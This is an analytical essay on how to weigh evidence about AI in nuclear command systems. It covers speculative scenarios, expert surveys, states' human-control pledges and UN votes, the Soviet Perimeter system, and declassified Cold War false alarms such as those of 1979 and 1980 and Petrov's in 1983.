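Some data cannot exist, and governments have to decide what to install without them. I think deduction, analogy and scenarios are legitimate methods in those cases, but there are fewer such cases than defenders of these methods tend to assume. Researchers could, for example, observe how warning officers treat a filter's mistakes. If they have not, the reasons are cost, access and secrecy, and speculation is a stopgap for a study that someone could run.

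Each of these methods can also establish something different. Deduction shows what follows if the premises are true. Lin asks readers to imagine an automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader still decides, so the state has kept its promise to have a human in the loop, but the leader knows only what the machine has supplied. This point needs no experiment, because the wording of the promise plainly allows the arrangement. The argument can't show that any state intends to build such a chain.

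Arguing by analogy means applying a finding from one setting to another, as with the flight simulators. Analogy is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. An author who relies on it should list the important differences between the settings, such as a warning officer's training, and say in which direction each is likely to change the result.

A scenario can show that a chain of events is internally consistent, and where someone could interrupt it. Johnson sets one in the Taiwan Strait in 2028. An American system estimates the chance of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours at 82 percent. An admiral overrules two officers who doubt the estimate and raises the alert level. Chinese commanders interpret this as preparation for an attack, their own system produces the same assessment, and they mobilise missile brigades. The American system processes the mobilisation as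 confirming evidence and raises its estimate to 95 percent.

The story is coherent, and the feedback between the two systems is worth taking seriously. But vivid detail makes a story more convincing while making it less likely. If a scenario needs seven steps and each has an illustrative 70 percent chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.7^7, or about 8 percent. The general danger may still be large, since many different stories could end in escalation, but a reader cannot judge it by how believable one story feels.

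An author also controls how a scenario ends. Johnson mentions a simulation from 2024 in which leaders slowed down to examine the AI's reasoning, which seems to be evidence against the worry that AI will rush them. But Johnson thinks such caution would probably raise tensions too, because commanders need speed. If haste and delay both count as dangerous, nothing leaders do in a crisis could contradict the argument.

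Another problem with using the scenarios as evidence is that Johnson wrote them with help from ChatGPT and other language models. Johnson also argues that such models lean towards escalation because scholars write more about escalation than about crises that fizzled out. The plots may therefore reflect the tendency they illustrate. Johnson presents them as a way to expose blind spots, not as predictions, and proposes testing the mechanisms in wargames with people and AI systems. Read that way, the scenarios are a useful source of hypotheses.

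Readers can easily miss a shift from "possible" to "likely". *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces a set of expert essays, begins with scenarios that "it is possible to envision", such as using non-nuclear weapons to cripple a rival's ability to retaliate. Two points later, it discusses ways new technologies "put strategic stability at risk". That claim needs evidence about actual capabilities and how leaders respond to them, not just an imagined scenario.

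### Lindsay's argument from institutions

Lindsay refers to a "large speculative literature" on military AI, both hopeful and fearful. His own argument is also deductive, but it makes testable predictions.

"Prediction and Judgment" bases its argument on the economics of decisions. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement about which outcomes matter, and an action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as what an image shows. As prediction gets easier, data and judgement become more valuable. In business, institutions supply both, because shared standards produce usable data and a company can usually settle what it wants. In war, opponents hide and deceive, the important events are rare, and people on the same side disagree about their aims, so the conditions that make war likely are also the ones least suited to AI.

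Lindsay then compares war with eight conditions that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) gave for tasks that suit machine learning. The conditions include plentiful examples, clear feedback and a process that does not change quickly. War seems to meet only one of the eight fairly easily, a tolerance for error, and Lindsay notes that nuclear operations may not meet that one.

The main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on its software and published his reasons in 1985. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first use, or repair it during a war that would last 30 to 90 minutes. Navy programmers, by contrast, flew out to ships by helicopter to fix their code.

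Lindsay concludes that automation will succeed where a task is already routine and well regulated, as in logistics, administration and intelligence analysis. Nuclear warning only partly fits this description. Its procedures are about as regulated as any in the military, and its sensors record real test and space launches, but they have never recorded a mass attack. Lindsay's reasoning therefore supports using software to spot a failing sensor more than using it to decide whether an attack has begun.

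Parts of the argument are out of date. One of the eight conditions is that the task should not need long chains of reasoning that draw on broad background knowledge, but language models have become much better at such reasoning since 2017. The theory also needs a predetermined measure of how "institutionalised" a task is, or it will fit any outcome.

### What expert surveys can show

Onderco and Zutt conclude from a survey and interviews with experts that emerging technologies destabilise nuclear deterrence but also create opportunities for disarmament. VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020) summarises the further detail they gave at a webinar in Vienna that year. The vast majority of survey respondents said that cyber capabilities, AI and hypersonic weapons were all destabilising, and they ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive.

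The webinar summary gives the number of experts as 427, while the published abstract gives 85. The researchers may have invited 427 people and received 85 replies, a response rate of 20 percent. If so, the sample could be skewed, because people who worry about new technologies may be keener to answer questions about them.

Even a perfect random sample of 85 would leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on a question on which the experts were evenly split. More respondents would shrink that margin, but the survey would still measure only beliefs, which is the larger problem. Experts on nuclear AI read the same articles and attend the same conferences. If most of them believe in automation bias because they have read about the Patriot, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the Patriot case.

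Researchers at IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, asked 30 experts to rate twelve emerging technologies, with 54 questions on each one's expected impact. They then used a machine-learning algorithm to group about 8,000 answers. This is a sensible way to find out which technologies the experts see as similar, but the large number of answers can hide the fact that they are all the opinions of 30 people.

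Surveys are good evidence of whether experts agree, which questions divide them, and which dangers they think should be funded first. They can therefore be used to check an author's claim that "experts agree". Their value for predicting events depends on how accurate the respondents' past predictions were, which is why Open Nuclear Network (2024) added 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accuracy, to the 110 experts in its survey of nuclear risk. But the superforecasters earned that record on other questions, since nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars.

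### Checking a forecast against events

Authors could build such a record by comparing what they wrote with what happened, but few do so in public. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp published an article on AI and nuclear stability in 2024 and revisited it in a 2026 interview, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

They report that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity, but the department has concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They also see modest progress on human control. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, a step their article had called for.

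This update is useful but is a limited test of the 2024 article, because no event could contradict the article's central argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. The Chinese statement fulfilled a recommendation, but it does not show that a prediction was correct or that the risk has fallen.

A better test comes from a 2019 paper in which Scharre, Horowitz and Velez-Green judged that cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead the adoption of machine learning, particularly in nuclear operations. That judgment could have turned out wrong, and the 2026 account suggests it was roughly right, at least for the United States. The confirmation is weak, since Scharre is an author of both and most of the relevant facts are secret. Saltini and colleagues could also be right that integration is already under way, because it can be under way and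 still be a low priority.

The same list fits Lindsay's theory only in part. He expected automation to do well in office work and intelligence analysis. Wartime planning and operations look less like routine administration, although the Pentagon's use of AI for them does not show that it worked.

Forecasts with a date and a probability would make such checks much easier. Suppose an analyst in 2024 had given an 80 percent chance that the Pentagon would not announce a machine-learning classifier for missile warning by June 2026. The Brier score, a standard method, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if not. The analyst would score 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, where lower is better. One score means little, but an average over thirty or forty such forecasts would begin to show whose judgement about nuclear AI deserves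 weight.

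## Reading the official record of state practice

Governments publish a good deal about their nuclear forces, but people who write about nuclear AI mostly quote the pledges. Other official sources can be better evidence of what a state actually does. From weakest to strongest evidence, the official sources are declarations, doctrine, laws, budget lines and contracts, test reports, and observed operations.

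### From declaration to observed operation

A declaration shows what position a government wanted others to hear at the time. It is easy to make, and the next government can drop it. Doctrine, such as the American Nuclear Posture Review, is somewhat better evidence because officers write plans from it. A law is better still because changing it takes a vote, but its force depends on its wording. Officials break the law if they spend money on something Congress has forbidden the Pentagon to fund, but they have more discretion if Congress wrote only that it "should not" happen.

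Budget lines and contracts show what a government is funding. Northrop Grumman's work on a filter for false missile tracks is evidence that the Space Force was interested in one in 2024. It doesn't show that warning officers use the filter today, because many military programmes never reach service. A test report would show how well the filter worked on the data used in the test. Operating records, or testimony from officers who had used it on duty, would be the best evidence. No test report or operating record for machine learning inside a nuclear command appears to be public.

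The ranking of sources depends on the question. Declarations are the best source for what a government wants its rivals to believe. The stronger sources are also better at proving that a system exists than that it does not. No contract can show that a government has refrained from automating a launch, so the evidence for promises of restraint consists almost entirely of declarations, doctrine and law.

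### What the nine states have declared

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements. The table gives one statement for each state and its vote on the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as Resolution 80/23. The NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members meet periodically to review it.

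| State | Wording | Document and date | Vote on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Against |
| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Against |
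| France | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Joint paper with the US and UK for the NPT conference, August 2022 | Against |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Against |
| China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint affirmation with the US, November 2024 | Abstained |
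| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Foreign Secretary's speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Abstained |
| Pakistan | "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" | Submission to the UN on military AI, after December 2024 | Abstained |
| Israel | No known pledge | None | Against |
| North Korea | No known pledge | None | Against |

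The American record is the longest. Besides the posture review and the joint paper, the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, as did Britain, France and Pakistan. The blueprint repeats the joint paper's language about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions.

Congress also made it American policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". As Hays quotes it, the section covers how weapon systems function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential order requires "positive human actions". The law is more specific than the posture review about messages and weapons. But it requires human action only in executing a decision, and does not address who or what informs that decision.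 It is also a statement of policy, worded with "should", and is much weaker than a ban on spending.

In 2026 it was briefly unclear whether the 2022 human-control pledge still applied. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March that he did not plan a formal new posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. He praised the declaratory policy of the first Trump term, but the pledge came from the Biden administration's review. The Trump administration settled the matter that spring in its national report to the NPT conference, which promised that a human would always stay in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

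The 2026 sentence omits the 2022 version's words "all actions critical to", so it could mean that a person is involved somewhere in the process rather than at every critical action. The change may only be tighter drafting, but it is worth checking whether the phrase returns in the next American document.

Britain introduced its pledge with the words "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which allowed for AI in those systems and promised only that political leaders would stay in charge of the weapons. France has mostly relied on the joint paper of 2022, and referred to it in its own 2026 report.

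The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* describes a 2024 briefing at which Paul Dean, a State Department official, asked both countries to match the Western declarations. On 16 November that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This publicly committed Xi to a position that his diplomats had not taken when Dean asked. But it was only a declaration, with no definitions and no way to check compliance, and it covered the decision itself but not the information behind it. In a white paper a year later, China called it "essential" that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", a general principle stated without mentioning nuclear arms.

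Russia's most recent statement is also its best. Its 2026 report added that the country's top military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. The Russian text's "decisive role" is vaguer than "control", although "the field of nuclear weapons" could cover more than the launch decision. The available English text is an unofficial machine translation, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either phrase. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, Russia called human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI, but opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition.

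India's wording is short and clear, but the source is a speech. In its submission, Pakistan endorses a principle that other states had committed to and urges the rest to commit to it too, but does not quite say what Pakistan itself will do. Its endorsement of the 2024 blueprint is therefore better evidence of its position.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a pledge about how it controls them. Its vote against Resolution 80/23 is almost its only relevant act on record.

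North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. Because a law carries more weight than a declaration, this is one of the strongest official statements any of the nine nuclear-armed states has made on the subject, and it suggests less human control at the moment of launch. But "automatic" could mean either a machine or officers with standing orders to fire, and no public evidence shows which arrangement North Korea has, if it has either.

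### What the UN votes show

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which demands human control of nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations lists six of them among the opponents, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The vote is poor evidence that the nuclear-armed states that voted no do not mean their pledges, because the Assembly asked for more than most of them had promised. It demanded human control and oversight of entire command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this, and to inform other governments voluntarily about how they were doing so. A state could object to any of these and still intend to keep a person in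 charge of launches. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no, and they have no nuclear weapons, so a no vote does not necessarily signal a plan to automate launches.

Some governments explained their positions in November 2025, after the committee voted on the draft. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records that Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address the particular challenges of ensuring human control in the nuclear field. Egypt regretted that Mexico, the sponsor, had given up much of the draft's ambition to win over the nuclear-armed states, which still did not support it.

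American votes on military AI also changed while the American nuclear pledge stayed much the same. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed a committee draft on AI in the military domain, which the United Nations recorded as a vote of 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a year later the United States voted against a similar general text, warning that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Dislike of UN rules on AI may therefore explain the American vote on the nuclear text too. This is an inference, but it fits the record better than the idea that Washington had given up its commitment to human control, which it reaffirmed a few months later.

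Diplomacy in 2026 produced meetings but few commitments. UN members held their first exchange on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The NPT conference, at which Russia and the United States had restated their positions, ended without consensus (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, at a conference that all nine of those states had boycotted (WSB Radio, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). None of this is evidence about what software any of the nine has installed.

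### What is documented about use

The best public evidence about actual use comes from US Strategic Command. Hays quotes the statement that its commander, General Anthony Cotton, gave to a Senate committee in March 2025. Cotton wrote that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that it needed data scientists. He saw opportunities to move "toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The statement confirms that the command intended to put machine learning into nuclear systems, and the word "toward" suggests that much of the adoption had not yet happened.

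A year later Cotton's successor went further. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the new commander as saying that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The commander linked this to analysing "vast data streams" and to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. The statement confirms that the command uses AI to analyse data, but not whether the data come from warning satellites, intelligence reports or maintenance logs. It would be true whether the AI ranks strike options or summarises documents for staff officers.

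Budgets are of limited use as evidence. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for NC3 covers the whole system and does not separate out AI, so it cannot support claims about spending on AI.

The same caution applies to plans for the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was revising its guidance to emphasise tactical weapons and limited strikes. Adding limited options would mean more plans to write, and AI could help planners write them, but this is only a reasonable guess about workload.

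For China and Russia, the published passages on human control state a principle but do not describe any equipment. Claims about their systems can still quickly become more definite. In its July 2026 fact sheet, the Arms Control Association wrote that militaries were integrating AI into all their operations, "including potentially" nuclear command. That September, Kimball wrote in the Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries "are racing to integrate AI tools" into conventional and nuclear command systems. Strategic Command's statements offer some support for the American part of this claim. Kimball cites no document there for the Chinese and Russian parts, which may rest on inference from those countries' wider military AI programmes. The inference may well be correct, but a reader should still record it as inference.

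A more specific claim is that Russia has added AI to Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for passing on launch orders if an attack kills the leadership. The system's existence has official support, since Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that it was on duty. It is plausible that Russia has updated it since, as it has much of its Soviet-era nuclear equipment. But there appears to be no public Russian statement, contract or test report confirming that Perimeter uses machine learning.

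The confusion probably arises because Perimeter automates part of the launch process and many authors call any automation "AI". A system can use fixed rules, without a classifier, to check whether contact with the capital has failed. The claim is therefore unsupported, although no public evidence refutes it.

### What a pledge leaves unsaid

Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act without permission but the operator can stop it. This works for a gun or a drone but is hard to apply to a warning filter, which selects no targets yet may determine what a president believes.

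The pledges differ on this point. The table below applies two of their wordings to four hypothetical arrangements. The judgements are debatable, which is part of the difficulty in interpreting the pledges.

| Arrangement | US and China, 2024: control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | US, UK and France, 2022: control and involvement in "informing and executing" decisions |
|---|---|---|
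| Software launches missiles on its own reading of the sensors | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A leader orders in advance that machines should launch if the capital falls silent | Arguably allowed, since a person decided | Forbidden, since no person takes part in executing the order |
| Software shows the president three options and drops a fourth | Allowed | Unclear: a person may or may not have reviewed the full list |
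| A filter discards a real alert before any officer sees it | Allowed | Unclear: depends on whether filtering is a "critical" action |

The Western wording is clearly better, but it depends heavily on the word "critical", and none of the three governments appears to have published a list of the actions it considers critical. The pledges also don't address automation bias. A commander who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's assessment, and approves it without checking, still counts as a human in the loop. Cotton could therefore promise both faster decisions and a human in the loop in the same paragraph of his 2025 statement without contradicting himself.

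Outsiders cannot verify what states say about their use of AI in nuclear systems. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the software in a command post. Few governments would let a rival inspect code that might contain weaknesses, and one that did could install a different version after the inspectors left. The Arms Control Association finds that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones are not actively discussing how to enforce human control. Some specialists propose fail-safe reviews, in which each state checks its own systems, but a rival would learn only what the state chose to publish.

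The pledges do have some value as evidence. The number of nuclear-armed states that had made one rose from three in 2022 to seven by 2026, which is good evidence that most of these governments see no advantage in appearing to hand the decision to a machine. Officers and contractors ordered to build such a system could also cite the pledge when objecting. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an Indian analysis of Resolution 80/23, lists uneven commitments among the things that limit progress, and the table of wordings supports this. But the seven states agree only about the launch decision, which no government was seriously proposing to automate, while most of the expert debate is about the software that comes before it.

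### When silence counts as evidence

The official record often doesn't show whether a state has a particular AI system. Whether the lack of disclosure is evidence that the system does not exist depends on how likely the system would have been to leave a public trace if it did.

Suppose an analyst assigns a probability *p* to a system's existence, and a search of public sources would find some sign of the system with probability *t* if it exists. If a system that does not exist leaves no sign, the probability that the system exists after a search finds nothing is *p*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *pt*). To use invented figures, suppose the starting probability is 30 percent. An empty search lowers it to about 4 percent if the search had a 90 percent chance of finding a sign of a real system, but only to about 28 percent if that chance was 10 percent.

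*t* is fairly high for a large new American programme, because Congress has to fund it, companies advertise their contracts, and trade reporters follow both. The lack of any sign of a programme to let AI order a launch is therefore decent evidence that the United States has none. But a software update to an existing classified system might cost little and appear in no public document, so the lack of any sign of machine learning in a particular warning display is very weak evidence that there is none.

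In Russia and China, *t* is low for almost everything in this field. It also depends on the search, because an analyst who reads only English could easily miss a Chinese procurement notice. "No public evidence" therefore sometimes means that nobody has looked in the right language.

A state's silence may reveal little about its systems, even after a direct request. Dean asked Russia in 2024 to match the Western pledge, but Russia apparently made no explicit nuclear statement of its own until the 2026 NPT conference. Nothing public suggests that Russia changed its systems before it made the statement. The delay may have had more to do with relations between Moscow and Washington than with any automation of Russia's forces.

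A government's silence is also stronger evidence when it would gain by speaking. A threat of automated retaliation deters only rivals who know about it, so if Russia had added AI to Perimeter to strengthen deterrence, it would have a reason to say so. Russia's silence is therefore evidence against the claim, but only weak evidence, because the Soviet Union had the same reason to announce Perimeter itself and kept it secret.

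## Using past false alarms and automated weapons as cases

Declassified records of Cold War false alarms are the closest public substitute for the operating records of a nuclear warning system. They describe real officers, sensors and time limits. None of the systems involved used machine learning, so drawing a lesson about AI from them takes four steps: establishing the sequence of events from records made at the time, identifying the cause, working out what would have happened if one circumstance had been different, and then asking whether the same cause could arise in a modern system.

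### Getting the sequence right

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the event to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Test data had entered the live warning display. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars that fed them data directly had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president, judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not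 on board.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on increased alert. His memo is strong evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the incident and could question the people involved, though it isn't conclusive because he also wanted to reassure the president. Bomber crews did start their engines during a false alarm seven months later, and the 2015 account may have merged the two events.

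The most famous story about the 1979 alarm probably took place on a different night. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, then called again to say it involved 2,200 missiles. Odom cancelled the warning one minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, dates this to November 1979, as does Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). An article by Kimball (2019), nearly identical to the Inter Press Service one, dates it to 3 June 1980.

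The story fits the June alarm better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and came from a fault that wrote 2s over zeros, which could easily produce a number like 2,200. Whatever the date, the story is Gates's recollection of what Brzezinski told him, which is weak evidence that Carter was a minute from having to decide.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the June alarm, gives the best account of it. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, and ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. Officers rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing,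 the numbers of missiles displayed followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

Official records contain mistakes too. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists the 6 June repeat of the alarm among the threat assessment conferences. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, puts it below that level, as does Hart and Goldwater's list. GAO also attributes an October 1979 alert to the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, on one page, and on the next attributes a March 1980 alert to the same radar. Any detail that an argument depends on is worth checking against a second record.

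### Finding the cause

Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that after four months of tests investigators could not reproduce the exact failure behind the 1979 false alarm. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The case is therefore good evidence that test data can leak into a live warning system, but poor evidence about operator error, including the common claim that someone loaded the wrong tape.

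The 1979 false alarm also differs from Lin's example of a training tape that supplies every signal of a real attack. Officers caught the 1979 error because the test data reached NORAD's displays but not the direct feeds from the sensors.

Investigators traced the 1980 false alarms to a faulty 46-cent chip, but the fault caused alarms only because of how NORAD had designed its messages. To show that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some zeros to 2s, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Afterwards NORAD changed the format, added a check on outgoing messages and installed a display to show them.

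An analyst who blames only the chip will conclude that the fix is better hardware, which has little to do with AI. If the cause was that a routine test message looked like a warning of war, the lesson applies to any software. The chip's role is also slightly uncertain, because Brown told Carter that July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests.

### Changing one circumstance

A claim about what would have happened otherwise is more believable when it changes only one thing, and when that kind of change is known to happen. Suppose every command post had received the same plausible missile count from the chip. The officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt. The sensors would still have detected no missiles, so the officers would probably have rejected the warning, perhaps more slowly.

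Sensors can also be wrong. On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. It had picked up a falling rocket body. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the duty officer technically should have started a call that included Brown and Brzezinski. The officers considered the call but did not start it at once. Their restraint was sensible, but it means that their judgment, rather than the procedure, stopped the alarm from reaching the top.

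In another case, on the night of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched real missiles in a training exercise, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that officers took five minutes to establish that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the chip had failed during those five minutes, officers checking the sensors would have found a genuine launch. This scenario changes history only modestly, since the two events happened within three months of each other.

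Hart and Goldwater, however, noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Safeguards that help people dismiss false alarms may also make them slower to accept a real one.

### What an alarm is worth

Officers are usually right to doubt an alarm, even from a very good system. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In 10 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of its alarms would therefore be real attacks.

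A contractor could truthfully advertise this system as detecting 99 percent of attacks. That figure doesn't reflect how often the system gives false alarms or how rare attacks are. Overall accuracy is even less informative. This system is right on 99.9 percent of days, but a broken one that never gives an alarm is right on 99.999 percent.

The invented false-alarm rate is generous. In the 18 months to June 1980, NORAD held four threat assessment conferences, or one every 137 days, and none involved a real attack. If false alarms came at that rate and the chance of attack stayed the same, about one alarm in 740 would be real.

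The same arithmetic shows why the direct sensor feeds mattered so much. In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.001, or 990. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 1 percent to about 91 percent. If the second sensor gives no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. But if a second screen only repeats the first system's output, the chance stays at 1 percent, and adding more such screens doesn't change it.

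Suppose a crisis has raised the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 100. A single alarm would then indicate a real attack about 91 percent of the time, and if the second sensor detects nothing, the chance is still 9 percent. An officer who believed a false alarm in those conditions would not necessarily be biased or careless. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 all came when an attack seemed unlikely, so they provide little evidence about how officers would react in a crisis.

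### Petrov and the limits of memory

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tenser time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Petrov rejected a warning from a new satellite system, which had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines and reported one American missile, then four more.

Historians have far better documents for the American false alarms than for the Soviet one in 1983. It became public in the 1990s through the memoirs of a Soviet general, Yuri Votintsev. Most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave about 15 to 30 years later. He recalled thinking that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles, that the system was too new to trust, and that ground radar had seen nothing. These are good reasons, but people who know how an event turned out tend to remember their reasoning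 as clearer than it was.

The alarm and its technical cause are fairly well established, and Petrov's doubts are plausible. The claim that he personally prevented a nuclear war is much weaker, because it depends on what his superiors would have done with a different report. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither superpower could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the data of a single system. Russia had an interest in saying so. But if the statement was true, his superiors would have responded to a report of a real attack by checking the ground radars, which showed no missiles.

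### Why "semi-automatic" matters

The Soviet Perimeter system is a case about design. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a working link to the leadership and, if there was none, passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. According to the National Security Archive, the crew there could then launch rockets that would transmit orders to missiles in their silos.

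Much of the public account of Perimeter comes from what Soviet insiders told Western researchers after the Cold War. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the system, said leaders would switch it on only in a crisis. He argued that it reduced the pressure to launch early, because a leader who received an ambiguous warning could activate it and wait. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said designers had proposed a fully automatic version and the military leadership rejected it. Both men had direct knowledge, but they were describing secret work from memory, and no released Soviet design document confirms the details.

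Faulty sensors and a broken link could start a war by themselves in a fully automatic system, while a person could still refuse to launch in a semi-automatic one. Schwartz and Horowitz define automated launch as a computer's ability to fire nuclear weapons without further human intervention. They write in their abstract that the Soviet Union deployed such a system, but their own description of the Soviet system, Perimeter, does not meet that definition.

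The difference may still be smaller than it sounds. The officers in the bunker would have lost contact with their leaders and had little evidence beyond the sensor readings. They could not have compared the warning with separate satellite and radar feeds the way SAC's officers did.

### Two shootdowns that authors often cite together

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system automatically tracked aircraft and displayed their movements. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, points to an explanation other than too much trust in a machine, though authors often present the case as an example of that.

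Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the data that Aegis had recorded. The system had correctly measured that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to misread the data. If the captain had followed the system's altitude reading, he would have had a strong reason to hold fire.

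Design still contributed, because the large screens in the ship's control room did not show altitude. Fogarty recommended changing that. His report also shows the limits of an official inquiry, since the public version did not disclose that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters when it fired. The former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged this only in 1992.

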